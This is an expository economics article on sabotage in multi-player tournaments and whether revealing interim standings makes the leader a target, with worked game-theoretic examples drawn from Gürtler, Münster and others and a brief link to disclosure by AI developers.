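# Disclosing interim progress in a race and the risk of sabotage against the leader

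## Tournaments, sabotage and information policy

A tournament, or contest, is a competition in which the prize depends on performance relative to rivals. Examples include promotions, patent races, elections and sports. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cara are colleagues competing for one promotion in December. Their manager tracks their sales and can post the totals in June. These totals show the interim standings, meaning the contestants' relative positions before the contest ends. Posting them might motivate all three to work harder. It would also show Ben and Cara that Ann is ahead, and they could sabotage her work in many ways, such as failing to pass on a message or giving her bad advice.

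Companies that develop advanced AI systems are in a partly similar position. Several of them pursue similar goals, a lead may be worth a great deal, and published test results show them roughly where their rivals stand. Proposals to make AI development safer often ask these companies to disclose more about their progress. Firms can also harm one another. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, cites an estimate that cyberattacks cost more than ten billion euros in Germany in 2017 and 2018. That total includes sabotage between competing companies, but there is no separate figure for it. News of who leads in AI might also help an attacker choose a target.

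### Working harder and doing damage

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compared tournaments, which pay workers by rank, with pay by output. It showed that both lead to the same efficient use of resources when workers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average earnings. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) added that pay by rank also encourages sabotage, because a worker can rise in the ranking by making a colleague produce less. Lazear's remedy was to narrow the pay gap between winners and losers, so that winning matters less. This also weakens the motive to work, so output may rise or fall.

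Productive effort is work that raises a contestant's own performance. Sabotage is a deliberate, costly act that lowers a rival's performance or chance of winning. If Ann and Ben compete on sales, Ann's hard work may also make Ben less likely to win, but unlike sabotage, it doesn't reduce his sales. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, gives a commercial example of sabotage from the 1890s. John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders.

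The survey also distinguishes sabotage from related behaviours. A saboteur acts to win, whereas someone who punishes a colleague for breaking a norm often expects no material gain, and someone who destroys for pleasure need not gain either. Risk-taking differs from sabotage because it requires no victim. Cheating can overlap with sabotage. A runner who takes a banned drug distorts only his own performance, but a boxer who puts an irritant on his gloves both cheats and sabotages his opponent. Sabotage can also be legal, as negative campaigning in elections usually is.

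Chowdhury and Gürtler write contestant *i*'s expected payoff as

πᵢ = w₂ + pᵢ(e, s) · Δw − cᵢ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here w₂ is what a loser receives and Δw is the prize spread, the winner's prize minus the loser's. The probability that *i* wins, pᵢ, depends on everybody's effort *e* and everybody's sabotage *s*, and cᵢ is the cost of *i*'s own effort and sabotage. Contestant *i* adds sabotage against a rival *j* until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in:

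(∂pᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ) · Δw = ∂cᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ

Sabotage increases with the prize spread and decreases with the penalty. Knowing the standings affects sabotage by changing how much contestant *i* expects to improve their chances by harming contestant *j*. If *i* is sure that *j* will outperform everyone else, *i* gains nothing by harming a third contestant, so *i* will sabotage only *j*, if anyone.

The evidence on prizes and penalties agrees with this condition, though most of it comes from laboratories and sports, because saboteurs elsewhere seldom leave records. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, ran repeated laboratory tournaments and observed more effort and more sabotage when the gap between the winner's and the loser's wage was wider. When the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed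 more fouls. It is a stretch to count extra defenders as sabotage, so the fouls are better evidence. The evidence on penalties includes judo, where obstructive acts became more frequent after a 2009 rule change let fighters commit one without a penalty.

Ben can also choose which rival to harm, which is called targeted sabotage and requires at least three contestants. Amegashie (2013), an earlier overview also titled *Sabotage in Contests*, credits the economist Kai Konrad with the observation that this kind of sabotage also helps the other rivals. Ben gets the whole benefit of working harder, but if he ruins Ann's figures, Cara's chances improve too, without any effort on her part. Each contestant would therefore rather leave the sabotage to someone else, and the saboteur's share of the benefit shrinks as the number of contestants grows. For this reason, Konrad's model predicts less sabotage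 in large contests.

Other acts of sabotage harm all rivals alike. In Stäbler's experiment, subjects could pay to reduce the performance of everyone else in their group but could not single anyone out. An earlier experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch worked the same way, and the number of contestants made no difference to sabotage, as one would expect when no bystander can benefit from it. Disclosing who leads can redirect sabotage that targets individuals, but it can at most change how often contestants use sabotage that hits everyone.

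### Who learns what, and when

An information policy determines who learns what about interim standings, and when. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that restricting information may be the most important policy against sabotage, ahead of smaller prizes and heavier penalties. Information policies differ in more than whether they reveal or hide the scores, and four questions cover most of the variation.

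In the promotion case, the manager organises the contest from outside it and decides whether to disclose interim progress. A patent race may have no such organiser, in which case each firm chooses whether to announce its own progress. Even an organiser cannot always control what contestants know. When the same people compete repeatedly, the winners of earlier rounds are public knowledge, so everyone can guess who the strong contestants are.

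Disclosure policies also differ in what they reveal. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) models a contest in which two players bid in two stages and the higher total bid wins. It divides the range of possible first-stage bids into cells, and each player learns only which cell the opponent's bid fell into. A single cell covering the whole range amounts to concealment, under which no contestant learns a rival's interim standing. A separate cell for every bid gives full disclosure. Two cells split at a cutoff reveal only whether the opponent's bid reached it. Announcing only the rank does not fit this scheme, because rank compares two bids, so the paper treats it separately. An organiser could also disclose partially by revealing the size of the gap without saying who is ahead. In a research race, the organiser might disclose that a contestant has reached a milestone.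 *Chasing Contests* (2024) compares public and hidden versions of a race that takes two breakthroughs to win, in which one contestant has already made the first at the start.

Goel and colleagues study a bidding contest without sabotage, which is a useful baseline. In equilibrium, the players' expected bids add up to the value of the prize whichever of these policies the organiser picks. Subjects in their laboratory test bid more than the theory predicts, but by a similar amount under four different policies. In some settings without sabotage, then, the information policy does not affect total effort.

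The risk of sabotage also depends on whether the ranking reaches somebody with both the motive and the means to harm the leader. The manager may show Ann her own rank in private, post the list for everyone, or report it to a director who has no stake in the promotion.

The last question is whether the manager can commit, that is, fix an information policy in advance and keep to it after seeing the standings. A manager who promises silence in January may want to break that promise in June, once she knows that the race is close and that saying so would make everyone work harder. The contestants know this, so they will try to infer what her silence means. Working backward from the end of the contest helps show how they do this.

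### Reasoning from the last step

Backward induction means finding the best choice at the last step of a game, then the best choice at the step before, given what will follow, and so on back to the start. A small example with invented numbers shows the method.

Ann, Ben and Cara are competing for a promotion worth 24 to the winner. In the first half of the year, only Ann chooses whether to work hard, at a cost of 3, or coast. The manager then posts the scores. In the second half, only Ben chooses whether to sabotage Ann, also at a cost of 3, or leave her alone. Cara makes no choices. If Ann worked hard, she leads with a two-thirds chance of promotion, and Ben and Cara have one-sixth each. Sabotage would return all three to one-third. If Ann coasted, each has a one-third chance, and sabotage would cut hers to one-sixth and raise Ben's and Cara's to five-twelfths each.

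| Ann's first half | Ben's second half | Ann's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | Leaves her alone | 13 | 4 |
| Works hard | Sabotages her | 5 | 5 |
| Coasts | Leaves her alone | 8 | 8 |
| Coasts | Sabotages her | 4 | 7 |

If Ben sees Ann in the lead, he sabotages her, because sabotage gives him 5 and restraint gives him 4. If he sees a level race, he leaves her alone, because restraint gives him 8 and sabotage gives him 7. Ann can foresee both responses, so she expects 5 from working hard and 8 from coasting, and she coasts. If she had assumed that Ben would never sabotage her, she would have worked hard, expecting 13.

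This pair of plans is a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that from every point the game could reach, even those it never does, each player's remaining plan is the best response to the others' plans. This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose Ben announces that he will sabotage Ann whatever happens. If she believes him, she works hard, because 5 is better than 4, and given that she works, sabotage is Ben's best choice. Neither would want to change plan alone, and a Nash equilibrium requires only that. But the arrangement depends on Ben's threat to sabotage Ann in a level race, where he would be worse off carrying it out. A promise by Ben to spare Ann if she leads would be equally empty. Where players cannot see everything that has happened, economists use related concepts that also require each player's beliefs to fit the others' plans.

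Workers can also draw conclusions from a manager's silence. In *Feedback in Tournaments under Commitment Problems*, Gürtler and Harbring study a manager who sees the gap between two workers before the final period and wants them to work as hard as possible from then on. Both workers try harder when they think the race is close, so a manager who has not committed to a disclosure rule will want to announce a narrow gap. The workers therefore take silence as a sign of a wide gap and slacken. This gives her a reason to announce a middling gap too, since it is narrower than the workers would otherwise assume. The same argument applies to successively wider gaps, until only the widest is left and she is indifferent between announcing it and staying silent. This process, called unravelling, stops short if the manager sometimes cannot report the gap credibly, perhaps because she has only impressions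 to go on. The workers then cannot be sure why she is silent, so she can conceal wide gaps by saying nothing. Neither worker can sabotage the other in this model, so the manager hides a gap only to avoid discouraging them. A manager who wanted to protect a leader from sabotage would also find it difficult to keep her silence from revealing information.

### Amount, target and early work

An information policy can change how much sabotage there is, who is sabotaged, and whether contestants benefit from working hard early on. These effects can change independently, though people tend to group them together as harm from disclosure.

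In the example with posted scores, Ben sabotages nobody, but the prospect of sabotage keeps Ann from working for half a year. Counting acts of sabotage would therefore miss the harm that posting does to the firm. If the manager hides the scores, Ben can no longer make his choice depend on them, and Ann does better by working whatever he does. She gets 13 rather than 8 if he leaves her alone, and 5 rather than 4 if he sabotages her. Ben can work this out, so he sabotages her, which gives him 5 rather than 4. Hiding the scores thus restores Ann's early work, but it also raises the number of acts of sabotage from zero to one and leaves Ann worse off, with 5 instead of 8. Ben can identify the leader without seeing the scores only because nobody except Ann could have got ahead in this simple example. If all three had been able to work in the first half, hiding the scores could also have left him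 unsure whom to sabotage.

A central concern in this research is that contestants will work less early on. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, treat heavier sabotage as an added disadvantage of becoming the leader, which a contestant weighs before deciding whether to get ahead. In the three-player model in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010), contestants who start level do no productive work and no sabotage in the first round.

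Stäbler compared contests that revealed the number of active contestants with contests that hid it. In theory, average effort and average sabotage are the same under both rules, yet the group produces more when the number is hidden. The difference comes mainly from cases with only one active contestant. If she knows she is alone, she does nothing because she has already won. Hiding the number keeps her working, with nobody there to sabotage her. The experiment largely supported these predictions. Hiding the number raised performance wherever the chance of being alone was at least 6 per cent, and made no difference where it was 0.4 per cent. Average sabotage did not differ between the two rules, except that hiding the number raised it slightly in the version with three potential contestants who each had a one-in-four chance of taking part.

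## Why a visible lead attracts sabotage

In the promotion example with posted scores, only Ann could work and only Ben could sabotage. Gürtler and Münster analysed a contest in which all three players can do both in each of two rounds. The idle first round mentioned earlier arises in this model even though the players don't mind working.

The three players compete for a single prize worth V. In each round, a player can work, which moves her one step forward. She can also sabotage one rival, but not both, which moves that rival one step back. Work costs nothing, and players work unless it would lower their payoff. Each act of sabotage costs k, which is less than V/18. Between the two rounds, everyone sees everyone's position. The player furthest forward after the second round wins, and a random draw settles ties.

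Assuming that work is no burden to Ann simplifies the analysis, because she can then have only a strategic reason to coast early on, which is concern about what her rivals will do once they see her position. If work were a burden, she might coast just to avoid it.

### The final round

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and sabotage costs 5. In the final round everybody works, since a step forward can only help. Whom they sabotage depends on their positions in the race. The table gives each player's expected payoff from the final round in the equilibria that Gürtler and Münster describe.

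| Positions before the final round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three level | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Ann and Ben level, Cara one step behind | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Ann and Ben level, Cara two or more steps behind | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Ann one step ahead, Ben and Cara level | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Ann one step ahead of Ben, Ben one step ahead of Cara | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Ann one step ahead of Ben, Cara two or more steps behind Ben | 95 | 0 | 0 |
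| Ann two steps ahead, Ben and Cara level | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| Ann two steps ahead of Ben, Cara behind Ben | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann three or more steps ahead of both | 100 | 0 | 0 |

When all three are level, Ann sabotages Ben, Ben sabotages Cara and Cara sabotages Ann. Each of them moves one step forward and one step back, so they tie. A one-third chance of the prize is worth 33.3, and sabotage costs 5, which leaves each of them with 28.3. None of them would do better by stopping, because if Ann, for example, left Ben alone, he would finish a step ahead of her and win.

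If Ann is alone in front by one step, both rivals sabotage her. She works and moves forward, but the two attacks push her behind Ben and Cara, who share the win. Attacking Ben wouldn't help her, because Cara would then win outright, so Ann doesn't spend the 5 on sabotage and gets nothing. Ben gains from attacking Ann even when he expects Cara to attack her too. If only Cara attacks, all three tie and Ben wins a third of the time. If he joins in, he wins half the time, which is worth an extra 16.7 to him and costs 5.

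Sharing the lead is also worse than trailing slightly. If Ann and Ben are level and Cara is one step behind, Ann and Ben have to attack each other, and Cara attacks one of them at random. That person drops out of contention, and Cara ties with the other. She wins half the time, while Ann and Ben each win a quarter of the time. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, cites an older parallel, Shubik's 1954 model of a three-person duel, in which the worst shot may have the best chance of surviving because everyone else has reason to aim at the best shot.

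A lead is dangerous when rivals can still cancel it by sabotage, but bigger leads are worth having. If Ann is two steps ahead of two rivals who are tied, their attacks only bring her back level with them, and she can knock one of them out of the tie with an attack of her own. If she is three steps ahead, no combination of attacks can stop her, so nobody tries. Against two tied rivals, her payoff is 28.3 with no lead, 0 with a one-step lead, 45 with a two-step lead and 100 with a three-step lead.

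The danger also depends on how many rivals are still in the race. If Cara has fallen two or more steps behind Ben, she can't win and won't pay to attack anyone. Ann, one step ahead of Ben, can then secure the prize by spending 5 to attack him, so she can expect 95, whereas the same one-step lead over two level rivals gave her nothing.

### Why nobody works in the first round

The players know all this when they choose what to do in the first round. Suppose all three start tied and Ann expects Ben and Cara to do nothing. If she also does nothing, they enter the final round tied and she gets 28.3.

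If she only works, she enters the final round one step ahead of both rivals and gets 0. If she only sabotages Ben, she and Cara enter it tied, one step ahead of him, and she gets 20 from that round minus the 5 she has already spent, or 15. If she does both, she is one step ahead of Cara, who is one step ahead of Ben, and she gets 28.3 minus 5, or 23.3. Every alternative is worse for her than doing nothing, and the same is true for Ben and Cara, so a first round without work or sabotage is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

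If sabotage were impossible, or cost more than a third of the prize, all the players would work in both rounds and tie, moving six steps forward in total. In the equilibrium with sabotage, they take only three steps forward, and the attacks in the final round cancel those, so total progress is zero. The players lose much less, since each gets 28.3 instead of 33.3, so almost all of the harm falls on whoever wanted the work done.

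The standstill can hold even if sabotage costs more than V/18. It depends on both rivals being willing to attack a sole leader, and the second attacker gains V/6 by joining in. If sabotage cost more than V/6, Ben would rather leave it to Cara, and a one-step lead would no longer be hopeless.

Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a later model, also by Gürtler and Münster, in which contestants suffer psychologically when rivals sabotage them. Contestants may then help their rivals in early rounds, or even sabotage themselves, to avoid becoming a target later.

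### Early attacks on the player who is behind

Studies of single-round contests with three or more players commonly find that favourites attract the most sabotage, and the final round here fits that pattern, but the first round may not. Suppose that Ann and Ben start level and Cara starts one step behind. If they entered the final round in these positions, Cara's payoff would be 45, and Ann and Ben would get 20 each. If an early attack pushes Cara back one more step, she is out of the race, and Ann and Ben get 45 each. The attack can be worth 25 to each of them, and it costs only 5.

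One attack is enough, however, so Ann and Ben would each prefer the other to pay for it. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster found, all three work in the first round and choose their sabotage at random, with fixed probabilities. Ann and Ben each attack Cara with probability *x*, and Cara attacks each of them with probability *y*:

x = ½ + √(¼ − k / (2(V/3 − k)))

y = (k − (V/4)(1 − x)) / ((V/3 + k)(2x − 1))

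The value of *x* makes Cara indifferent between hitting back and doing nothing. Hitting back helps her only if exactly one of Ann and Ben attacks her. If both do, she is too far behind to recover, and if neither does, she is already well placed. The value of *y* makes Ann and Ben indifferent between attacking her and not.

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 5, *x* is about 0.90 and *y* about 0.08. Cara loses 1.8 steps to sabotage on average, and Ann and Ben lose 0.08 steps each. Ann and Ben both attack her in about 81 per cent of such contests, although one attack would usually have been enough. Over the two rounds, Ann and Ben can expect about 40 each, and Cara about 0.4.

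Ann and Ben held back from working when everyone started level, but they don't here. If Ann coasted while Ben worked and pushed Cara back, the three would usually end up one step apart, with Ann in the middle. She would then get 28.3 from the final round, whereas working would have given her 45.

Visible standings can therefore make the player in last place a target as well as the leader, depending on how much of the contest remains. Chowdhury and Gürtler also mention that in a contest between two teams whose members depend on one another's work, the most effective target may be the other team's weakest member.

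### An equilibrium in which everyone works early

Konrad observed that sabotage also helps the victim's other rivals. An attack on a leader is therefore a public good for them, which creates a coordination problem in the three-player game. Whether Ben should attack Ann depends on what he expects Cara to do, and several sets of expectations can be mutually consistent.

When Ann is two steps ahead of Ben and Cara, who are level with each other, an attack by one of them achieves nothing if the other leaves her alone. There is therefore also an equilibrium in which nobody sabotages anyone and Ann wins the full 100. Gürtler and Münster set it aside because Ben and Cara would both do better if they attacked her together.

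The same problem produces an alternative to the paper's main result. When all three players start level, working in the first round without sabotaging anyone can also be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium. They then enter the final round level and get 28.3 each, the same as if they had all done nothing.

This equilibrium holds only if nobody would gain by coasting. If Ann and Ben work and Cara doesn't, she is one step behind two joint leaders. Under the pattern of attacks described earlier, she would get 45, more than she would get by working. But the final round has other equilibria from the same positions. In one, Cara attacks Ann, Ann attacks Ben, and Ben attacks Ann or Cara with equal probability. Ben then wins half the time, and Ann and Cara each win a quarter of the time. Cara gets 20, less than she would have got by working.

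Gürtler and Münster find this equilibrium less plausible because it requires Ben to attack Cara half the time even though Ann is ahead of her. That makes sense only if he is confident enough that the others' attacks will wipe out Ann's lead. Gürtler and Münster believe that attacking the leader is focal, meaning that players would expect it of one another without any agreement. If they do attack the leader, the equilibrium with early work no longer holds.

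The players get 28.3 whether or not they work early, so the payoffs can't settle which they will do. That is a judgement about what people expect. The difference is large for an employer, because the players advance three steps in total if they work early and none if they don't. Laboratory results favour the paper's reading. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that contestants who led before the final round attracted more sabotage, and that the prospect of this reduced early work.

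### More players and more rounds

The three-player game moves in whole steps, so two attacks can take a leader from first place to last. To check that the standstill doesn't depend on this, Gürtler and Münster also built a more general version. It has three or more contestants and any number of rounds from two upwards. Contestants choose any amount of work and sabotage, both are costly, and some people may find them cheaper than others do. A contestant's final output is

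output = starting position + own work − sabotage received + luck

The largest output wins. The cost of sabotage depends only on its total amount, however a contestant divides it among rivals.

The argument starts from a result in Münster's paper on single-round contests. Suppose Ann is more likely to win than Ben. Cara can move a little of her sabotage from Ben to Ann without extra effort. Lowering Ann's output helps Cara only when she also beats Ben, and lowering Ben's output helps her only when she also beats Ann. Since Cara is more likely to beat Ben, she gains from the move. (This requires a technical condition on luck, which most commonly used distributions satisfy.) She will keep shifting her sabotage until Ann and Ben are equally likely to win. If everyone sabotages all of their rivals to some extent, the same reasoning applies to every contestant, so each of the *n* contestants wins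 with probability 1/n.

A lead built up in earlier rounds therefore doesn't improve anybody's chance of winning or reduce the cost of competing in the final round. In that round, contestants work until the cost of a little more work equals gV, where *g* depends only on the number of contestants and the distribution of luck. They sabotage until the cost of a little more sabotage equals gV/(n − 1). Neither amount depends on the standings, which determine only how the sabotage is divided. Nobody works in the second-to-last round, because work there has a cost and no benefit. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in a contest of ten rounds, the first nine would pass without work or sabotage.

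A lead hurts the leader less here than in the three-player game. Münster shows that sabotage by the other contestants narrows the gap between two rivals but doesn't reverse it. The leader in the three-player game therefore falls to last place because that game moves in whole steps. Work takes no effort in that game, so people stop working only if a lead would hurt them. When work does take effort, they stop even if a lead would merely fail to help them.

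The general version also avoids the problem of competing equilibria. Contestants can still divide their sabotage in many ways, but each gives everyone the same chance of winning. If the final round always has this balanced form, nobody works before it in any subgame perfect equilibrium.

Contestants must be quite similar to have equal chances of winning. In an example Münster worked out, some contestants have low costs of work and sabotage, others have high costs, and costs rise with the square of the amount. Two low-cost contestants and one high-cost contestant can have equal chances if the high costs are at most 2.5 times the low ones. For one low-cost contestant and two high-cost ones, his formula gives a limit of 1.6, and for ten contestants, half of each kind, it gives 1.25. Luck must also play a large enough part. If one contestant is much better than the rest, the others all sabotage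 only her, but she still wins more often than anyone else.

Equal chances also require contestants to be equally vulnerable. If Ben is easier to damage than Ann, he wins less often. The equalising effect also depends on each attack doing the same damage, however many others hit the same victim. Münster contrasts this with a 2003 model by Chen in which each further attack on the same victim does less damage. In that model, the contestant with the highest expected output doesn't necessarily suffer the most sabotage.

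When all contestants are equally likely to win, the ablest still work more than the others, so for many common cost functions they end up with a lower payoff. Münster concludes that the ablest may stay away and leave the prize to someone less able. This can happen even without standings, because contestants who know one another well already know whom to attack, and the ablest can foresee the attacks before the contest begins.

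### What the standstill depends on

Gürtler and Münster name four assumptions behind their main result: a single prize, at least three players, a lead that can still be overcome, and standings that everyone can see.

Unlike a promotion, some contests have more than one prize. Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, favoured dismissing the worst performers. If only the person in last place loses their job, Ben gains little by attacking Ann at the top. He only has to finish ahead of somebody, so he may attack whoever is near the bottom, and Ann's lead then protects her. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (Huang, Hsueh and Zhao, 2024) also associates the levelling effect with winner-take-all contests, where sabotage can make it hard to tell who is best.

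The standstill disappears with only two players. If Ann and Ben play the same game without Cara, both work and sabotage in both rounds. Each has an even chance of winning 100 and pays for two attacks, which leaves 40 on average. Ann can't avoid Ben's attacks by coasting, because he has nobody else to attack. There is also more sabotage, with four attacks in total instead of the three in the game with Cara.

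A strong contestant can be at risk of sabotage even from a single rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler review several two-sided contests in which the stronger side suffers more sabotage. In one model, tested on German football matches, weaker contestants get less out of productive work and so rely more on sabotage. In judo data, higher-ranked fighters face more obstruction, and in a laboratory experiment with pairs, better players suffered more sabotage. In a model by Ishida, contestants don't know each other's ability, and an early success reveals it, so able contestants have a reason to hide their strength at first. None of these explanations requires a choice between victims, so they can apply to contests between two people.

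Pairing off a larger group in a knockout contest doesn't always prevent sabotage either. A semi-finalist meets only one rival at a time, but she would like a weak opponent in the final, so she has a reason to interfere in the other semi-final. As Münster points out, she could help the weaker player there and sabotage the stronger one. However, according to *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020), players who abstain from sabotage in a four-player knockout can be more likely to win under some conditions.

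The assumption about reach matters because a large enough lead is safe. Gürtler and Münster consider a round of work worth three steps or more. Ann could then work while the others did nothing, put herself beyond reach and win for certain, so the standstill would end. By the payoffs in the table, even two steps would be enough, since a two-step lead gives her 45 and doing nothing gives her 28.3. Easy and effective sabotage helps preserve the standstill by keeping any lead within reach. Gürtler and Münster leave open the case in which a contestant can get beyond reach but only with considerable effort.

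Finally, the players must be able to see the ranking after the first round. Gürtler and Münster expect players to work hard from the start if the ranking is hidden, because they can't target the current leader. Gürtler and Münster treat this as obvious and don't solve that version of the game.

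## What hiding the standings changes

In their 2013 paper, Gürtler and colleagues argue that when the organiser hides the standings, the leader no longer attracts heavier sabotage, because her rivals don't know she is ahead and can't single her out. This makes early work worthwhile again.

Their argument concerns the incentive to work. The total amount of sabotage is a separate matter, and hiding the standings can increase it.

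Economists call a race with public positions closed-loop and one with hidden positions open-loop. Aoyagi (2010) reports a common argument that players slack off in closed-loop races because, once somebody leads, the followers can't expect to catch up. That argument doesn't involve sabotage. It predicts that effort falls only after somebody has pulled ahead, whereas the threat of sabotage discourages players from pulling ahead.

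### The three-player game with hidden standings

The three-player game from the previous section shows how hiding the standings affects both work and sabotage. The prize is again worth 100 and an attack costs 5, but players now learn nothing between the two rounds, not even whether a rival has attacked them. The results below are a new calculation from Gürtler and Münster's rules, not a published finding.

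When the standings are hidden, players get no news between rounds, so each player can plan both rounds at the start. Her rivals can't react to her work, so working can only help her. In every equilibrium, therefore, everyone works in both rounds.

The standstill breaks down when the standings are hidden because Ann can gain by working in the first round. Suppose Ben and Cara keep to their plans from the visible game. They do nothing in the first round. In the second, both work, Ben attacks Cara, and Cara attacks Ann. Ann attacks Ben, as before, but she now also works in the first round. When her rivals could see this, both attacked her and her payoff fell from 28.3 to 0. Now they can't see it, so only Cara attacks her, and Ann finishes one step ahead of both and gets 95.

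Ben and Cara have the same reason to work early. If all three worked twice and attacked once, in the second round, they would tie and get 28.3 each. But Ann could add an early attack on Cara, which would leave only Ben level with her. She would win half the time and get 40 after deductions for her two attacks. The others could do the same, so each player ends up attacking in both rounds.

In the resulting equilibrium, each player works twice and attacks each rival once. Everyone moves two steps forward and two steps back, so all three tie. A one-third chance of the prize is worth 33.3, and the two attacks cost 10 in total, so each player expects to earn 23.3.

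No player can do better by changing her plan. If Ann spares Ben, he finishes a step ahead of her and wins. If she attacks him twice and spares Cara, Cara wins. Coasting in either round puts her behind both of them. Giving up sabotage would save her 10, but she would certainly lose and end up with 0 instead of 23.3. The players can also arrange their attacks differently, such as by each attacking one rival twice, but every equilibrium in which nobody randomises has six steps forward and six attacks.

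When the standings are visible, the standstill involves three acts of work and three attacks. Hiding the standings doubles both and leaves each player 5 worse off, because each makes one more attack. Total progress is zero in both cases, because the extra attacks cancel the extra work.

Hiding the standings increases sabotage because visible standings also discourage early attacks. If Ann attacked Ben in the first round of the visible game, she and Cara would become joint leaders, which is a bad position before the final round. Hiding the standings removes the danger of being ahead, whether a player gets there by working or by attacking a rival.

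With only two players, hiding the standings makes no difference. Ann and Ben work and attack in both rounds under either rule, and each gets 40.

### Whether sabotage is possible early

The increase in sabotage depends mainly on whether players can attack in the first round. In the promotion example, Ben could withhold messages from Ann all year, but he might be able to disparage her to the director only when the director is about to choose. If all sabotage were possible only at the end, the visible game would still have its standstill, because early work would still make Ann a target. In the hidden game, everyone would work in both rounds but attack only in the second.

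| Standings | When players can attack | Steps forward | Attacks | Total progress | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Both rounds | 3 | 3 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Hidden | Both rounds | 6 | 6 | 0 | 23.3 |
| Visible | Second round only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 28.3 |
| Hidden | Second round only | 6 | 3 | 3 | 28.3 |

If players can attack only in the second round, hiding the standings adds three steps of progress without adding sabotage or leaving the players worse off. Hiding the standings therefore works best alongside measures that prevent early sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention Lazear's proposal to place contestants in different locations, where interfering with one another would be harder.

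Penalties can also reduce sabotage. Once each player has attacked once, a second attack raises a player's chance of winning from one-third to one-half, which is worth 16.7. If the penalty for each attack were between 16.7 and 33.3, players in the hidden game would attack only once each, even if they could attack in both rounds, and would still work twice.

These comparisons also assume that the players would do no early work if they could see the standings. In the less plausible equilibrium described earlier, everyone works in both rounds of the visible game, so no early work is lost. Hiding the standings would then only raise the number of attacks from three to six and reduce total progress from three steps to zero. The case for concealment therefore depends on whether leaders attract attacks.

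An organiser could also hide the scores but reveal who sabotaged whom. In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler report that laboratory subjects retaliate against saboteurs and that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage. They recommend making acts of sabotage public because the threat works only if victims can identify their attackers and meet them again. In the three-player game, however, a list of first-round attacks could reveal the standings. If everyone expects everyone else to have worked, they can tell who is ahead from the list alone. Chowdhury and Gürtler also cite an experiment in which subjects could retaliate against retaliation, and warn that the damage may then escalate.

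Contestants may also hold back from early sabotage that others will see for a reason other than the fear of becoming a target. In a model by Kräkel, which the survey describes, contestants first decide whether to help or sabotage each other, then observe those decisions and choose how hard to work. Someone may help a rival to make the race less equal, because a close race would force both of them to work harder. Helping reduces effort only if the rival sees that the race has become less close, so hiding the first-stage decisions would remove this motive.

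### When work and sabotage can vary in amount

In the three-player game, hiding the standings doesn't increase total progress unless something limits early attacks. That is partly because one attack exactly cancels one step of work. In Gürtler and Münster's more general model, contestants can do more work than attacking, or vice versa.

With visible standings, contestants in that model neither work nor sabotage before the final round. In that round, the marginal cost of work equals gV and the marginal cost of sabotage equals gV/(n − 1), where *g* depends on the number of contestants, *n*, and the distribution of luck.

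When standings are hidden, a unit of work or sabotage has the same effect on final output in every round, and nobody can respond to it in the meantime. If neither gets harder or easier from one round to the next, hiding the standings raises early work and early sabotage from zero to their final-round levels.

A numerical example, again a new calculation, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that luck follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. Then

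g = (n − 1) / (n(n + 1))

For three contestants, *g* is 1/6. If the prize is worth 3, gV is 0.5. Suppose the cost of work in each round is half the square of the amount, and the same formula gives the cost of a contestant's total sabotage. Each contestant then works 0.5 and sabotages 0.25 in every round she is active, dividing the sabotage equally between her two rivals.

In a contest of two rounds, hiding the standings raises each contestant's work from 0.5 to 1 and her sabotage from 0.25 to 0.5. Her expected output after sabotage rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the organiser gets more output. The contestants are worse off, because each now works and sabotages in both rounds but still has a one-third chance of winning. Her expected payoff falls from about 0.84 to about 0.69.

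The figures for visible standings are based on the assumption that rivals can cancel any lead worth building, which in this example means a lead of up to 0.375. If a contestant worked 0.5 in the first round while the others did nothing, she would keep an advantage of about 0.125 in output after sabotage. The effort would reduce her payoff by 0.125, while the remaining advantage would add only about 0.06.

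Output rises because the three contestants each do twice as much work as sabotage. With these cost formulas, the ratio of work to sabotage is one less than the number of contestants, so ten contestants would each do nine times as much work as sabotage. This is Konrad's point about large contests, and it makes hiding the standings more attractive when there are many contestants.

The effect of hiding the standings also depends on how much effort sabotage takes. If each amount of sabotage took half as much effort as the same amount of work, three contestants would do equal amounts of both, and expected output would be zero whether or not the standings were hidden. If sabotage took even less effort, contestants would destroy more than they produced in each active round, so hiding the standings would reduce output further by adding another such round.

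### Who gets sabotaged

In these models, hiding the standings doesn't reduce sabotage in the final round. When everyone starts level in the three-player game, that round has three attacks whether the standings are hidden or shown. The final-round total is also the same in the more general model. Any increase in sabotage therefore comes from earlier rounds.

Hiding the standings also does not change who suffers sabotage when contestants start level, since attacks are spread equally either way. In the three-player game with visible standings, nobody works early because the others would concentrate their attacks on a leader. Nobody takes the lead, so this threat is never carried out, and each player suffers one attack. Hiding the standings removes the threat and makes early work worthwhile again, even though each player then suffers two attacks.

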